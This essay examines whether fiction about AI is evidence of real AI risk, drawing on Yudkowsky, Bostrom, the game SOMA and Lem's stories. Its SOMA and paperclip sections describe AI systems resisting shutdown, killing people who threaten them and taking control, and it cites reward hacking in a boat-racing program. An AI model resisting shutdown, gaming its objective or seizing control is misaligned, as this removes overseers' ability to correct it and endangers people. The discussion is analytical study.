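# Whether fiction about artificial intelligence tells us anything about real AI risk

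## When a story counts as evidence

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do serious harm, in the worst case by escaping human control or causing human extinction. Novelists and film-makers explored this possibility long before engineers had built any dangerous AI, and people who argue about the risk still cite their stories. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep human beings in capsules and feed them a simulated world. Isaac Asimov's robots obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a person or let one come to harm. These events are invented, so they are an odd basis for an argument about what will happen.

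Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer who has argued for many years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. More than half the time when he first mentioned the subject, he wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), people asked whether he meant something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He would answer that he tried not to generalise from fictional evidence, meaning an invented event that someone treats in an argument as if it had really happened. Some listeners laughed and saw the point. Others defended the example, and their argument was reasonable. They said that nobody was claiming the film was true, and that science fiction writers had already thought about the future, so there was no need to start again from nothing.

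### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky replies first that a story has to commit to one outcome. A forecaster can put 60% on the stock market going up and 40% on its going down, but a novelist has to choose. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Characters may not know what comes next, but their author has to decide it, along with their clothes, manners and earrings. Each detail adds an assumption. A short label such as "the Matrix scenario" then makes all these assumptions look like one, which encourages the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts.

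A reader objected in the comments that chance did enter into a story he had once plotted with the dice and rules of a role-playing game. Yudkowsky answered that how the author arrives at the outcome makes no difference, since someone who rolls a die and then announces that the market will fall still hasn't analyzed the market. His answer is right about a single story, but not necessarily about a large number of them. Another commenter brought up programs for the board game Go, which judged a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. Each of those games has a single outcome and contains no probabilities, but the count is still informative. Many novels taken together would be informative in the same way if authors drew their plots at random from the futures that could really follow, but authors don't choose plots that way. So the missing probabilities matter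 less than Yudkowsky suggests, and the way authors choose their plots matters more.

Yudkowsky next argues that a possibility needs evidence before it is even worth considering. Suppose a question has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, all equally likely at the start. Each bit of evidence for an answer doubles its odds. After 98 bits, the odds on one particular answer are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and seven more bits bring it to about 97%. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the answer among the others, and very little to confirm it. Someone who opens by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules has, in Yudkowsky's terms, jumped to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits that would have made it worth asking about.

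He returned to this error in another essay, *Privileging the Hypothesis*, in which a detective pulls the name Mortimer out of a hat and proposes that the police investigate him. Suppose three detectives each suggest a personal enemy as the suspect. Mortimer has brown hair, Frederick has black hair and Helen is blonde. A witness then reports that the person leaving the scene had brown hair, and the police conclude that Mortimer did it. The report is evidence against Frederick and Helen being guilty, but the police have forgotten everyone else in town with brown hair. Films can supply the same sort of shortlist. If a person has only robot war and robot servants in mind, any news of a disobedient machine looks like confirmation of robot war, although it also fits many futures that films haven't shown.

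The choice of story also limits the possibilities people discuss. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001: A Space Odyssey* or like Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. People who start from *The Matrix* begin with two armies and the question of who wins. This leaves out how many different kinds of mind "artificial intelligence" could cover, how much depends on initial conditions, and the chance that people will take the problem seriously beforehand and act on it.

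Yudkowsky noticed that people cite films as if they were historical cases, even when they don't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films, yet people asked "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" just as they might ask about the fall of some Italian city-state. He had caught himself doing the same thing. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most technologically advanced character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who did not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and then realised he was treating a fictional character as evidence. Vinge's decision to write Tunç that way might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected, but Tunç's condition is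 not evidence of what connecting brains to computers would do, because Vinge invented it.

This last part of the argument is a psychological claim, which Yudkowsky supports with anecdotes. A commenter complained that he does not estimate how often people commit the fallacy or how much it harms them. The complaint is fair, and only experiments on viewers can provide those estimates, but the logical part of the argument does not depend on them.

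### How storytelling bends the future

If the main problem is how authors choose their plots, it helps to know which plots they prefer. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place. Such an end may be far more probable than a war in which human heroes beat back an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for people's tendency to overrate outcomes that make good stories, because they take their sense of what is realistic partly from fiction. His remedy was to lower one's confidence in dramatic futures and raise it in boring ones. This only corrects a distortion in the reader's intuition, since how often films show an outcome, whether quiet extinction or a robot war, is not evidence of how likely it is.

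For more specific distortions Yudkowsky sends his readers to a list of science fiction's biases that the economist Robin Hanson posted in 2006. Hanson was quoting. The list comes from John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction, and it first appeared in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), the newsletter of an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. Cramer held that good storytelling and accurate prophecy are basically incompatible, for these reasons:

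- A story needs conflict and suspense, and a technology with too much power spoils both.
- The future has to look enough like the present for readers to find their way around, so most authors extend present trends and allow few radical changes.
- Characterisation calls for a small cast, whereas real technological revolutions involve thousands of key people.
- Characters cannot be much more intelligent than the person writing them, even when greater intelligence is an important part of the change.

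Every item on the list bears on AI. The need for suspense leads writers to invent machines that humans can only just defeat. The small cast leads to the lone inventor. Cramer's example is Leo Frankowski's novel *Copernick's Rebellion*, in which two clever and lucky men carry out an entire revolution in biotechnology. He also discusses Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, the novel in which Tunç appears. Its characters were in suspended animation when everyone else on Earth disappeared in the "Singularity", Vinge's name for an explosion of technological progress, so Vinge did not have to describe it. As Cramer remarks, this leaves the reader with little idea of what such an explosion would involve or how to prepare for it, and those are the things a forecaster would most want to know.

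In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson objects that science fiction writers often combine reasonable physics or computing with laughable economics, which seriously weakens their projections. A reader who checks only whether the machines in a story could work will miss this problem.

### What a likelihood ratio measures

"Evidence" has an exact meaning in probability theory, and with it one can say how much a story weighs. An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H if E is more probable when H is true than when H is false. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more:

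P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)

where P(E | H) stands for the probability of E given H. To bring a belief up to date, multiply the odds on H by this ratio. At a ratio of 1 the odds stay where they were, and the observation is no evidence at all.

E has to be something that happened. For *The Terminator*, E is the fact that a studio made a film about a computer starting a nuclear war, not the war itself. The ratio therefore compares the probability of such a film in a world where machines are going to revolt with its probability in a world where they are not. Authors write about robot revolts because they make good plots, and would do so in either world. Say the chance of finding films like this is 99% in the first world and 90% in the second, which gives a ratio of 1.1. Someone who began by giving a machine revolt a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplies 1/9 by 1.1 and gets odds of about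 0.122. That is a probability of 10.9%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

More films add little to the evidence from the first, because film-makers borrow from earlier films. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay remarked that science fiction draws largely on other science fiction. Once one film about a robot revolt has done well at the box office, we should expect nine more whatever real machines are going to do. The ratios for those nine are therefore very close to 1, and the estimate stays near 10.9%. If all ten films were independent, each with a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, and the estimate would rise from 10% to 22%.

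A story can be stronger evidence if its author knows something about the danger. Suppose an engineer at an AI company publishes a novel as a veiled warning, and such a novel is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A 10% probability of danger would then rise to 25%. All the extra weight comes from what the engineer knows, and an essay setting out the engineer's reasons would serve the reader better, since reasons can be checked. A story is also weaker evidence the more freely its author could have written a different outcome from the same premises, because the outcome then reflects the author's preference.

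### Four claims a story might support

Fiction is poor evidence of how likely something is, but people also use stories in arguments for other purposes. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked whether he might cite *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Roger Williams's novel about an AI whose moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer never considered. He wanted to show one way such a breakdown could happen, not to claim that "it's happened before". A claim about how something could happen needs a different test from a claim about its probability. We should separate four claims: that something is possible, how it would come about (its mechanism), how likely it is, and what we would value or decide if it happened.

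The easiest claim to make from a story, and to overstate, is that something is possible. Audiences easily follow *The Terminator* even though it depends on time travel, so a story's coherence does little to show that physics or engineering would allow its events. Stories are more useful against the claim that something could never happen. If someone holds that a machine that always obeys cannot harm its owner, one coherent case of obedience ending in harm refutes the claim, provided engineers judge that each step could also occur in reality.

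When a story describes a mechanism, the reader can check whether each step follows from the one before or is true only because the author says so. If the breakdown in *Prime Intellect* follows from the way its designer wrote the rules, a real set of rules could have the same flaw, but if it happens only because the plot needed a disaster, the story is no evidence of such a flaw. Mechanisms can also make a story more vivid, and a commenter who was writing a paper on self-replicating killing machines in space warned that a vivid example makes a problem seem more likely as well as clearer. In his paper he credited the novelist Fred Saberhagen with the idea of such machines and took nothing else from the novels.

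Fiction can support claims about value without any observation of the future, because the reader's judgement of an imagined case is real. Another commenter reported that the television series *Battlestar Galactica* had changed his mind about the rights of machines, such as whether one may destroy a robot without a trial, torture it, or marry it. His change of mind shows something about what he values, but he was judging robots played by human actors. Someone replied that all his questions seem to depend on how closely the machine resembles a human mind, which the producers had decided when they invented the robots. What he learned about his values applies to real machines only to the extent that they share the features he was responding to.

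### Insight without evidence

In *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), the cryptographer Wei Dai accepts nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote, including that fiction provides little evidence, but argues that it can provide insight. Dai listed several ideas that had greatly influenced his life and that he had taken from one science fiction novel, Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A perfect reasoner, who already saw every consequence of everything it knew, would have gained nothing from the book. But people fail to think of hypotheses that deserve a serious probability given what they already know, and a novel can bring one to their attention.

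Mathematics has clear examples of this. No observation can settle whether the prime numbers ever run out. But someone who supposes that they do, multiplies them all together and adds one can prove that they never run out, because none of the primes on the supposedly complete list divides the result. That person has gone from doubt to certainty without any new evidence. A commenter on Dai's post used this proof to illustrate an insight, which the commenter defined as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Another commenter went further and argued that merely encountering an idea is slight evidence for it, because somebody probably did some thinking to produce it. That may be true of an idea from an engineer, but for an idea from a scriptwriter we are back to the ratio of 1.1.

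Asimov's First Law provides an example of this kind of insight about AI. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay described realising, some time after finishing the robot stories, what would happen if somebody built the law into real machines. People come to harm from ice cream, rock-climbing and childbirth, so a robot that may not let a human being come to harm through inaction would have to lock everybody in padded cells. The law is a misspecified objective, a goal that produces what its makers did not want when a machine pursues it as stated. The reader's argument relies on the wording of the law, not on what Asimov's robots do in the stories.

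Some of Dai's readers thought he had conceded too much to fiction. One of them wrote under the post that in a sane world people would get their ideas about the future from serious analysis of what could happen, not from stories set in whatever barely plausible world would entertain. His example was the difference between the Terminator and the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips. The example is a good one because, although both are invented, the paperclip maximiser's outcome follows from a stated goal. But the serious analysis has often not existed. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson found that economists, who do understand social science, almost completely ignored the long-run effects of specific technologies they could already foresee, which left the subject to novelists.

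Other critics took Yudkowsky and his allies to be rejecting fiction wholesale. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, a 2008 blog post, reports the complaint that "hard-core" futurists, including Yudkowsky, had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. This overstates the position in the 2007 essay, which attacks one use of stories. A comment below the essay offers one of the better defences of reading them. It says that people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, and to think this is the only possible future because they have not encountered a hundred others. The comment directly follows a question to Yudkowsky about whether he still recommended the genre, and may be his own answer.

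It fits his argument in any case, because the detective's error was to consider only one name, and a person with a hundred names in mind is less likely to fix on Mortimer. How much it helps to imagine a hundred futures depends on how different they are from each other. A commenter who had collected science fiction stories about enhanced intelligence was surprised that they contained so few useful ideas about its consequences.

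### Thought experiments and novels

Philosophers had already been debating a similar question about thought experiments. A thought experiment is an imagined case that people use to work out what follows from stated premises, or how we judge the case. In a famous example, Galileo imagines tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo thus showed that the assumption leads to a contradiction without needing a physical experiment.

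John Norton, a philosopher of physics, argued in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* (1996) that there is nothing mysterious about thought experiments, because they are arguments. One can write out Galileo's premises and conclusion without the story about the stones. Norton's view suggests a test for fiction about AI, which is whether the conclusion still follows from the premises once the characters and setting are removed. The padded cells pass this test, but the war in *The Terminator* fails it because the story takes as a premise that the computer decides to attack, which is the point in question.

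Catherine Elgin thinks that a test of this kind excludes too much. In *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014) she argues that a novelist, like an experimenter, removes the clutter of ordinary life to make a pattern in it visible. Jane Austen in effect ran a tightly controlled experiment by limiting herself to three or four families in a country village. Readers learn to recognise the pattern elsewhere, even if they cannot state it as the conclusion of an argument.

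Jerome Stolnitz had earlier found much less in Austen. In *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992), he asked what truth readers learn from *Pride and Prejudice*, and answered roughly that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart. People can learn that without a novel, and nothing in the novel confirms that it is true of real people. Truths from art also lack the methods and experts that science has for checking its claims.

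Stolnitz is hard to answer when a story about AI teaches a general lesson. The idea that weapons may turn on those who build them, for example, was a commonplace long before Skynet. He is less convincing about Asimov's First Law, because the idea that a rule against harm could require imprisoning everyone is not a commonplace, and many of Asimov's readers never think of it. Norton can still claim that case, though, because the argument works without the stories. Elgin's position is strongest on questions of value, where the aim is to discover how the reader responds. A list of premises about a machine that begs not to be switched off may leave someone quite unsure what they would do, while an hour with a story about that machine may make their answer clear.

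## SOMA and the machine told to keep humanity alive

Norton's test and Elgin's both apply to *SOMA*, a horror game that the Swedish studio Frictional Games released in 2015. Its plot contains an argument about how a machine with a benevolent purpose could go wrong, which we can state without the story. The game also makes players decide, several times, whether to switch off something that may be a person.

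SOMA is set in 2104, after a comet has destroyed all life on the Earth's surface. A small crew has survived in PATHOS-II, a group of research stations on the Atlantic floor, where an AI called the WAU (short for Warden Unit) runs the machinery and has the task of keeping people alive. By the time the game begins, almost all of the crew are dead or changed beyond recognition. The player controls Simon Jarrett, who goes for a brain scan in Toronto in 2015 and seems to wake up under the sea a moment later. He is actually a copy of the scan, which the WAU has installed in a dead woman's body, and the original Simon died long ago.

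Two inventions make this possible. Structure gel is a substance the WAU uses to repair and rebuild machines and bodies, both living and dead. Brain scans copy a person's memories and personality, and the copy can run in a robot or in a simulated world. Catherine Chun, an engineer at the station, has used the scans to build the ARK, a simulated world for copies of the crew. Simon spends much of the game trying to launch it into space.

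### How the WAU goes wrong

The SOMA Wiki, a fan-run encyclopedia of the game, describes the WAU as docile until the comet struck. Preserving humanity then became its main task. Nobody had told it exactly what a human being is, or what state a person must be in to count as preserved. The wiki records a line in which Johan Ross, the specialist responsible for the WAU, asks whether walking corpses would be enough, or a group of machines that think they are human.

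Amy Azzaro, a technician, stays behind to automate a power plant while her colleagues move to another station. According to a fan-made timeline in the LP Archive, a collection of annotated playthroughs, she has an accident that should have killed her, and the WAU keeps her alive by making her a pair of artificial lungs. This would be a rescue in an ordinary emergency, where paramedics put people on ventilators expecting a hospital to take them off later. PATHOS-II has no such hospital, so Azzaro is still attached to the wall, conscious and unable to move, when Simon finds her months later. The WAU has kept her alive, as a good emergency system should, but it has no instruction for what to do afterward.

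Thomas Grip, the game's creative director, described the WAU's reasoning to Kotaku Australia, a games news site. The WAU sets out to preserve life and concludes that keeping people "breathing and thinking" is enough. If they also need happiness, it can inject them with the right drugs. Grip said that a directive may work well until something happens that its programmers never planned for, such as the death of the rest of the world. The machine then keeps following its instructions, with strange results, because nuances are very hard to program.

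Breathing and thinking are normally a good substitute for what the crew wanted. On an ordinary day, anyone on the station who is breathing and thinking is also walking about, talking to friends and deciding what to have for dinner, so a machine that protects the first two protects the rest. The comet and the gel break this connection, because the WAU can now keep a body breathing without any of the rest. It puts many of the crew into trances or dreams. At one point it catches Simon and builds him a simulated world from his memories, which the critic Grace Benfell describes in Bullet Points Monthly's *A Difference in the End* (2024) as dank, incomplete and not fully human. It also loads scans of the crew into robots, and many of these copies go mad or keep believing they have human bodies.

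### The argument without the characters

Written out as premises, the plot looks like this:

1. Engineers give a machine the goal of keeping humanity alive, without an exact account of what that means. This could be true of a real system.
2. The machine pursues a substitute that it can detect and bring about, such as breathing bodies and running minds. This could also be true.
3. In normal conditions, whatever achieves the substitute also achieves what the engineers wanted, so nobody notices the difference. This could be true too.
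4. Conditions change, and the machine gains the means to achieve the substitute alone. The comet, the gel and the brain scans are stipulations, but conditions do change after engineers have written a goal, and machines do gain new abilities.
5. Nobody corrects the machine or switches it off in time. The game stipulates this, though it could happen.
6. Therefore the machine achieves the substitute, and people lose what they wanted it to protect.

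The first premise is easy to accept, because exact goals are hard to write, and a rule that sounds reasonable can fail in a case nobody considered. Frictional gave an example in *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA* (PlayStation Blog, 2015). A self-driving car must either drive off a bridge, killing its passenger, or hit a car with four people in it. If its programmers tell it to save the largest number of lives, it may kill its owner. If they tell it to protect its passengers at all costs, it may run over pedestrians.

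Engineers have also seen a machine pursue a substitute for its intended goal, on a small scale. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its goal was the score, on the assumption that a high score meant a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but it scored higher than human players. The score was a misspecified objective, and the flaw appeared without a catastrophe like the comet in *SOMA*. The fifth premise was false here, however, because the researchers could stop the program.

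The second premise is the most doubtful when applied to a machine as capable as the WAU. A system that can rebuild lungs and run human minds should be able to work out that nobody wants to spend a year attached to a wall. A present-day language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, could explain in a few sentences what is wrong with Azzaro's condition. The usual reply is that a machine may know what people want but have no goal that makes it act on that knowledge. Frictional gives this reply in its post, suggesting that everything we hold sacred could mean nothing even to an extremely intelligent AI. But *SOMA* doesn't test the reply, because the WAU can't think, according to the SOMA Wiki. The game therefore combines enormous power with very little understanding, and this combination is a stipulation too.

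The fifth premise depends on one man's decision. In the LP Archive's account, Ross persuades a colleague to remove the external controls on the WAU, which leaves it as the station's sole caretaker. Real organisations might remove a safeguard for their own reasons, but we can't learn from the game how often they would.

The writers were free to choose a disaster other than the comet. In an earlier draft, a nuclear war had already killed most of humanity before an asteroid killed the rest. Ian Thomas, who worked on the game, recalls in Frictional Games' *Q&A with Frictional writer Ian Thomas* that the team dropped this version as too coincidental, and that "double apocalypse" became their phrase for any plot that was hard to believe. They wanted a believable story, which in this case was also the more probable one, since two disasters together are less likely than either alone. They kept the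 comet because the plot needed a crew with nowhere to go, but the argument needs only some change that nobody planned for.

### The paperclip thought experiment

Kotaku Australia reports that the WAU was partly inspired by a thought experiment called the paperclip maximiser. The studio's post describes the thought experiment and calls it an angle that *SOMA* would explore. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named good-story bias, made the paperclip maximiser famous in *Superintelligence* (2014).

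At first the machine does what its owners hoped and runs their paperclip factory more efficiently. Suppose it then becomes far more intelligent than any human being. Its goal sets no limit on the number of paperclips, so it always has a reason to make more. It also has a reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. It has a use for all the material it can find, including the atoms in human bodies. None of this requires it to hate anyone. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome "perverse instantiation", in which a machine accomplishes the goal that people set for it and destroys them in the process (The Register, 2015).

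Kotaku's reporter adds that the idea was really Yudkowsky's, but gives no source. Bostrom had used the example in print by 2003, in the paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so it was at least twelve years old when *SOMA* came out.

Unlike the paperclip machine, the WAU has orders to keep people alive. Paperclips have nothing to do with human welfare, and a reader may feel that the machine's makers simply forgot to mention people. Critical Video Game Studies compares *SOMA* with a *Doctor Who* episode in which the orders have the same omission. Machines told to repair a spaceship by any means run out of spare parts and use the crew. The obvious correction is to add an order to keep the crew alive, but the WAU fails even with such an order. Its failure is closer to the padded cells that follow from Asimov's First Law.

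It is less clear whether the WAU also resists being switched off, as the paperclip machine would. At a station called Omicron, a dispatcher prepares to carry a batch of altered gel to the WAU's core and destroy it. Before she can leave, the implants in the crew's heads explode. The LP Archive timeline says the WAU did this to stop her, whereas the SOMA Wiki leaves open whether it was deliberate or a side effect of the WAU's efforts to revive Ross. More study of the game might settle the plot question, but it would not tell us whether a real machine would defend itself.

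### Counting one argument twice

SOMA adds about as little to Bostrom's thought experiment as a second film about a robot revolt adds to the first. Bostrom reached his conclusion by philosophical argument, and the game's designers reached much the same conclusion by following a story through. But they started with his thought experiment, so the game is not independent support for his conclusion.

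Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a powerful AI with a badly written goal would be disastrous. If Bostrom's argument doubles those odds to 1 to 2, the reader's estimate rises to 33%. Counting *SOMA* as a second argument of equal strength would double the odds again to 1 to 1, or 50%. The extra 17 percentage points come from counting Bostrom's argument twice.

*SOMA* also has other sources. Mikael Hedberg, its main writer, told Leonardo Andrade of *Typebar Magazine* that the original pitch was to start inside the head of a robot at the bottom of the sea, and that the mystery came before the philosophy. In The Skinny's *SOMA and the evolution of survival horror in videogames*, Grip lists novelists such as Greg Egan and Philip K. Dick among his influences, along with philosophers of mind such as Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers. These influences may have given the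 game independent things to say about consciousness, but it borrowed its ideas about machines and their goals. Stanisław Lem's story about a machine built to impose order at least avoids this problem, because he wrote it decades before Bostrom's paper.

Repeating an argument doesn't confirm it, but applying it to a new case may reveal a gap or show that it covers more than its author claimed. *SOMA* replaces the goal of making paperclips with that of keeping humans alive, which suggests that the original argument doesn't depend on a silly goal. Readers can check this from the premises, without treating the game as evidence.

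### The players who sided with the WAU

Grip had not expected players to side with the WAU, but Kotaku Australia found that many did. It quotes a player called 1-1is0, who argued that the WAU protected every mind it had started equally, however damaged, and killed people only when they threatened all the minds it was storing. The player thought that with more time it would probably have built proper robot bodies for everyone. Grip said that "tons of people" argued along these lines, dismissing the ARK as hellish and pointing out that Simon had turned out pretty well. He had never seen it that way, but conceded that the argument was pretty good.

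Players had other reasons for defending or criticizing the WAU. Benfell writes that it doesn't horrify her, partly because she sometimes finds it egotistical to want to live on as a single conscious being. Kotaku's reporter would rather take his chances on the ARK. A reader replied that life there could become worse than anything on PATHOS-II, because someone else would have total control of the simulated world. The blogger at Ambigaming Corner once worked with people with profound disabilities, some of them in constant pain and apparently unaware of where they were. She and her colleagues used to ask one another what separated having a life from merely existing. She thinks the WAU only keeps people existing, but adds that the humans in the game can't say what saving humanity would look like either.

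These reactions mix predictions with value judgements. The claim that the WAU would have improved is a prediction about an invented machine, and only its writer could make it true. Hedberg told Andrade that the WAU tries everything to save humanity and that Simon is the first stable "human" it produces. If Hedberg had written Simon as one more broken copy, there would be much less evidence for that hopeful prediction. A value judgement need not depend on the plot in this way, since a player who thinks a conscious mind in a robot is as much a person as anyone else can still think so whether or not Simon stays sane.

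The disagreement about value also bears on the first premise of the argument. If people who have explored the whole of PATHOS-II still can't agree on whether the WAU is failing, engineers would struggle to write down in advance what it ought to preserve. The game made this observation about real people possible, but it is a modest one, because fans on a forum are not a random sample and nobody counted the two sides. The players had also accepted some large assumptions to follow the plot. Grip points out in VideoGamer's *Horror from philosophy* that anyone who takes the game's premise for granted has accepted that there is no soul and that a machine can be conscious.

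Engineers might avoid part of the difficulty by having the machine ask people what they want. Sarah Lindwall, the last survivor whom the WAU has not altered, asks Simon to turn off her life support. The first robot he unplugs protests that it was happy. A directive to respect both wishes would do better than one to keep everyone alive, but the engineers would first have to decide whether the robot's wish counts.

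That depends on which copies are people. 1-1is0 reads the WAU as treating each running copy as a separate human being. Some of the crew believed that anyone who died at the moment of the scan would live on inside the ARK, and several killed themselves because of it. The ending counts against them, as Tampere University's *The Ending of SOMA* explains, because Simon sends his scan to the ARK and finds himself still at the bottom of the sea, while another Simon wakes up in the simulation. So the WAU may have the better theory of what a copy is, but that theory makes its directive dangerously easy to satisfy. If every copy is a person, a machine can save humanity by making more copies, and the number of human beings becomes a quantity to increase, like the number of paperclips.

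### Whether to destroy the WAU

Near the end, Simon reaches the WAU's core. There Ross, whose mutated body the gel has kept going, begs him to destroy the WAU. If the player agrees, Simon puts his arm into the core and poisons it with the altered gel. The player can also refuse, and the ending is the same either way. As Benfell notes in Bullet Points Monthly, the game doesn't keep count of the player's acts of mercy and murder, and none of the player's choices affect the fate of humanity.

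Some players felt cheated by this. In a forum thread that himmatsj (2015) started, one of them called it a shallow choice because it had no repercussions. Grip told Game Developer that he wanted the choices to stop players from hurrying past questions they would rather not think about, and that he never meant them to produce a branching story. The lack of consequences helps in finding out what people value, because nobody can choose by guessing which answer the designers will reward. But it also makes the game less useful as guidance about a real system. Whether to shut down a machine that keeps people alive would depend largely on what happened to those people afterwards, and *SOMA* has the same ending whatever players decide.

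## Lem's stories of obedient, competing and evolving machines

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) wrote about machines that cause disaster by following orders long before Bostrom or *SOMA*. In December 1953 a Polish weekly printed his story about a machine that destroys a people while doing what they asked. Lem returned to dangerous machines many times. Two military computers compete for resources in *The Investigation* (1959), evolution turns abandoned robots into a deadly swarm in *The Invincible* (1964), and artificial insects replace soldiers in a 1983 story. None of these machines rebels or hates anyone. Lem also discussed machine intelligence in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of essays, so we can compare his stories with his arguments.

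### The planet of shiny discs

The story from 1953 is now the twenty-fourth voyage in *The Star Diaries*, a series of satirical tales about the space traveller Ijon Tichy. He visits a planet whose inhabitants have given a machine all power, hoping it will bring harmony and prevent mass unemployment. The machine has turned them into shiny discs and arranged them in pleasant patterns across the planet, which meets both aims because the patterns are harmonious and no one is left who needs a job. A machine could do this without any feelings about people, though the bookseller Blackwell's describes this one as ruthless.

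The story's argument is that a great many arrangements are harmonious, including plenty in which nobody is alive. Living people move about, quarrel and want different things, so an arrangement that includes them is harder to produce and maintain. A machine whose only goal is harmony therefore has a reason to prefer discs, and if it has all the power, nobody can stop it. The harmony Tichy's hosts asked for doesn't require bodies, which the WAU at least had to keep breathing.

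This conclusion follows without Tichy or his planet. It depends most on the premise that people hand over all power at once and cannot take it back. If the machine could only make proposals, somebody would reject the one about the discs. Lem makes the premise believable by making the rulers idiots, called the Phools in English, whose governing body is the Plenum Moronicum. No country in 2026 has given a machine that much authority. People delegate narrower tasks and keep the right to withdraw them, though that right is less useful once nobody remembers how to do the work. The premise that the machine has no other goal is also less obvious than it was in 1953. A language model can infer from its training text that people who ask for harmony want to be there to enjoy it, but, as with the WAU, it may not act on that.

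Lem was also joking. The literary scholar Wołk (2017), in *Nie być Indiotą*, compares the *Diaries* to the philosophical tales of the Enlightenment, which use implausible events to make readers reconsider what they take to be true, good or normal. Most of the planets Tichy visits are caricatures of mid-twentieth-century Earth. The communist censors who approved the 1954 collection took it for a satire of capitalism and missed many parallels with their own society. The discs are therefore poor evidence of what Lem expected real machines to do, but they are more useful for finding out what a reader values. For example, a reader who objects to the arrangement of discs, even though it is painless and attractive, learns that they did not want harmony for its own sake.

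Lem wrote too early to have borrowed the idea from Bostrom, but that doesn't make their accounts two separate confirmations of it. Both men could have started from stories about wishes that come true too literally, which are at least as old as King Midas.

### Two computers and a parliament

*The Investigation* is a detective novel about corpses that seem to move by themselves in English mortuaries. At one point a scientist called Sciss explains where he thinks the nuclear arms race is heading. Once each side can destroy the other within about twenty minutes, more powerful bombs are pointless, but neither side dares to stop competing. Only the commanders' brains leave room for improvement. Since nobody can improve a human brain, each side builds a computer to do its planning. From there the argument runs:

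1. Two powers are in an arms race, and each believes that it cannot afford to fall behind.
2. The side whose computer sees further ahead wins. Sciss's example is a chess machine that foresees ten moves and always beats one that foresees eight or nine.
3. Seeing further ahead takes a bigger computer, with more data about society and more influence over matters such as steel production.
4. If a parliament debates the computer's requests, the rival can take the lead during the delay.
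5. The two powers fail to reach an agreement.
6. Therefore each power gives its computer what it asks for, beginning with its own enlargement, and parliament loses control.

The argument doesn't depend on the corpses, so it easily passes Norton's test. Another character asks whether Sciss is forecasting that the Earth will become a chessboard, with people as pawns. Sciss agrees about the chessboard but adds, in a rough translation, "this is not a forecast. I just make conclusions." He had once proposed to prevent the outcome by making the fifth premise false, through an agreement on any terms.

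The second premise is the most doubtful. Strong chess programs often draw, and a losing chess player can't destroy both sides. But Sciss began by saying that either side can end the world in twenty minutes. If that remains true, a computer that sees ten moves ahead doesn't win the war, because a rival that sees only nine can still destroy them both. Sciss must also assume that a good enough plan could disarm the rival before it fires. It may be enough that governments fear this, since a frightened government will pay for a bigger computer even if its fear is unjustified.

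The fourth premise depends on how fast the computers improve. If they double in power every twenty years, a parliament that debates for three months lets the rival get less than 1% ahead, which is a small disadvantage to accept for having a parliament. If they double every year, the same three months put the rival 19% ahead. If they double every week, thirteen doublings make the rival about 8,000 times as powerful, and it wins before parliament votes. Sciss's long contest between two evenly matched machines therefore needs a moderate speed, fast enough that debate gives the rival a significant lead but not so fast that one side wins at once.

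Parts of the argument look more realistic in 2026 than in 1959. The United States and China compete over AI, and developers want ever more computing power. But company executives are the ones who ask for it, private investors provide much of the money, and neither country has a single computer that plans for the whole state.

### Turchin's forecast

Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on global risks, quoted Sciss at length in a 2016 post, *AI safety in the age of neural networks*, and called the passage a prediction. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Turchin expected them to dominate AI for ten to twenty years and to improve without any sudden jump, doubling in power about once a year.

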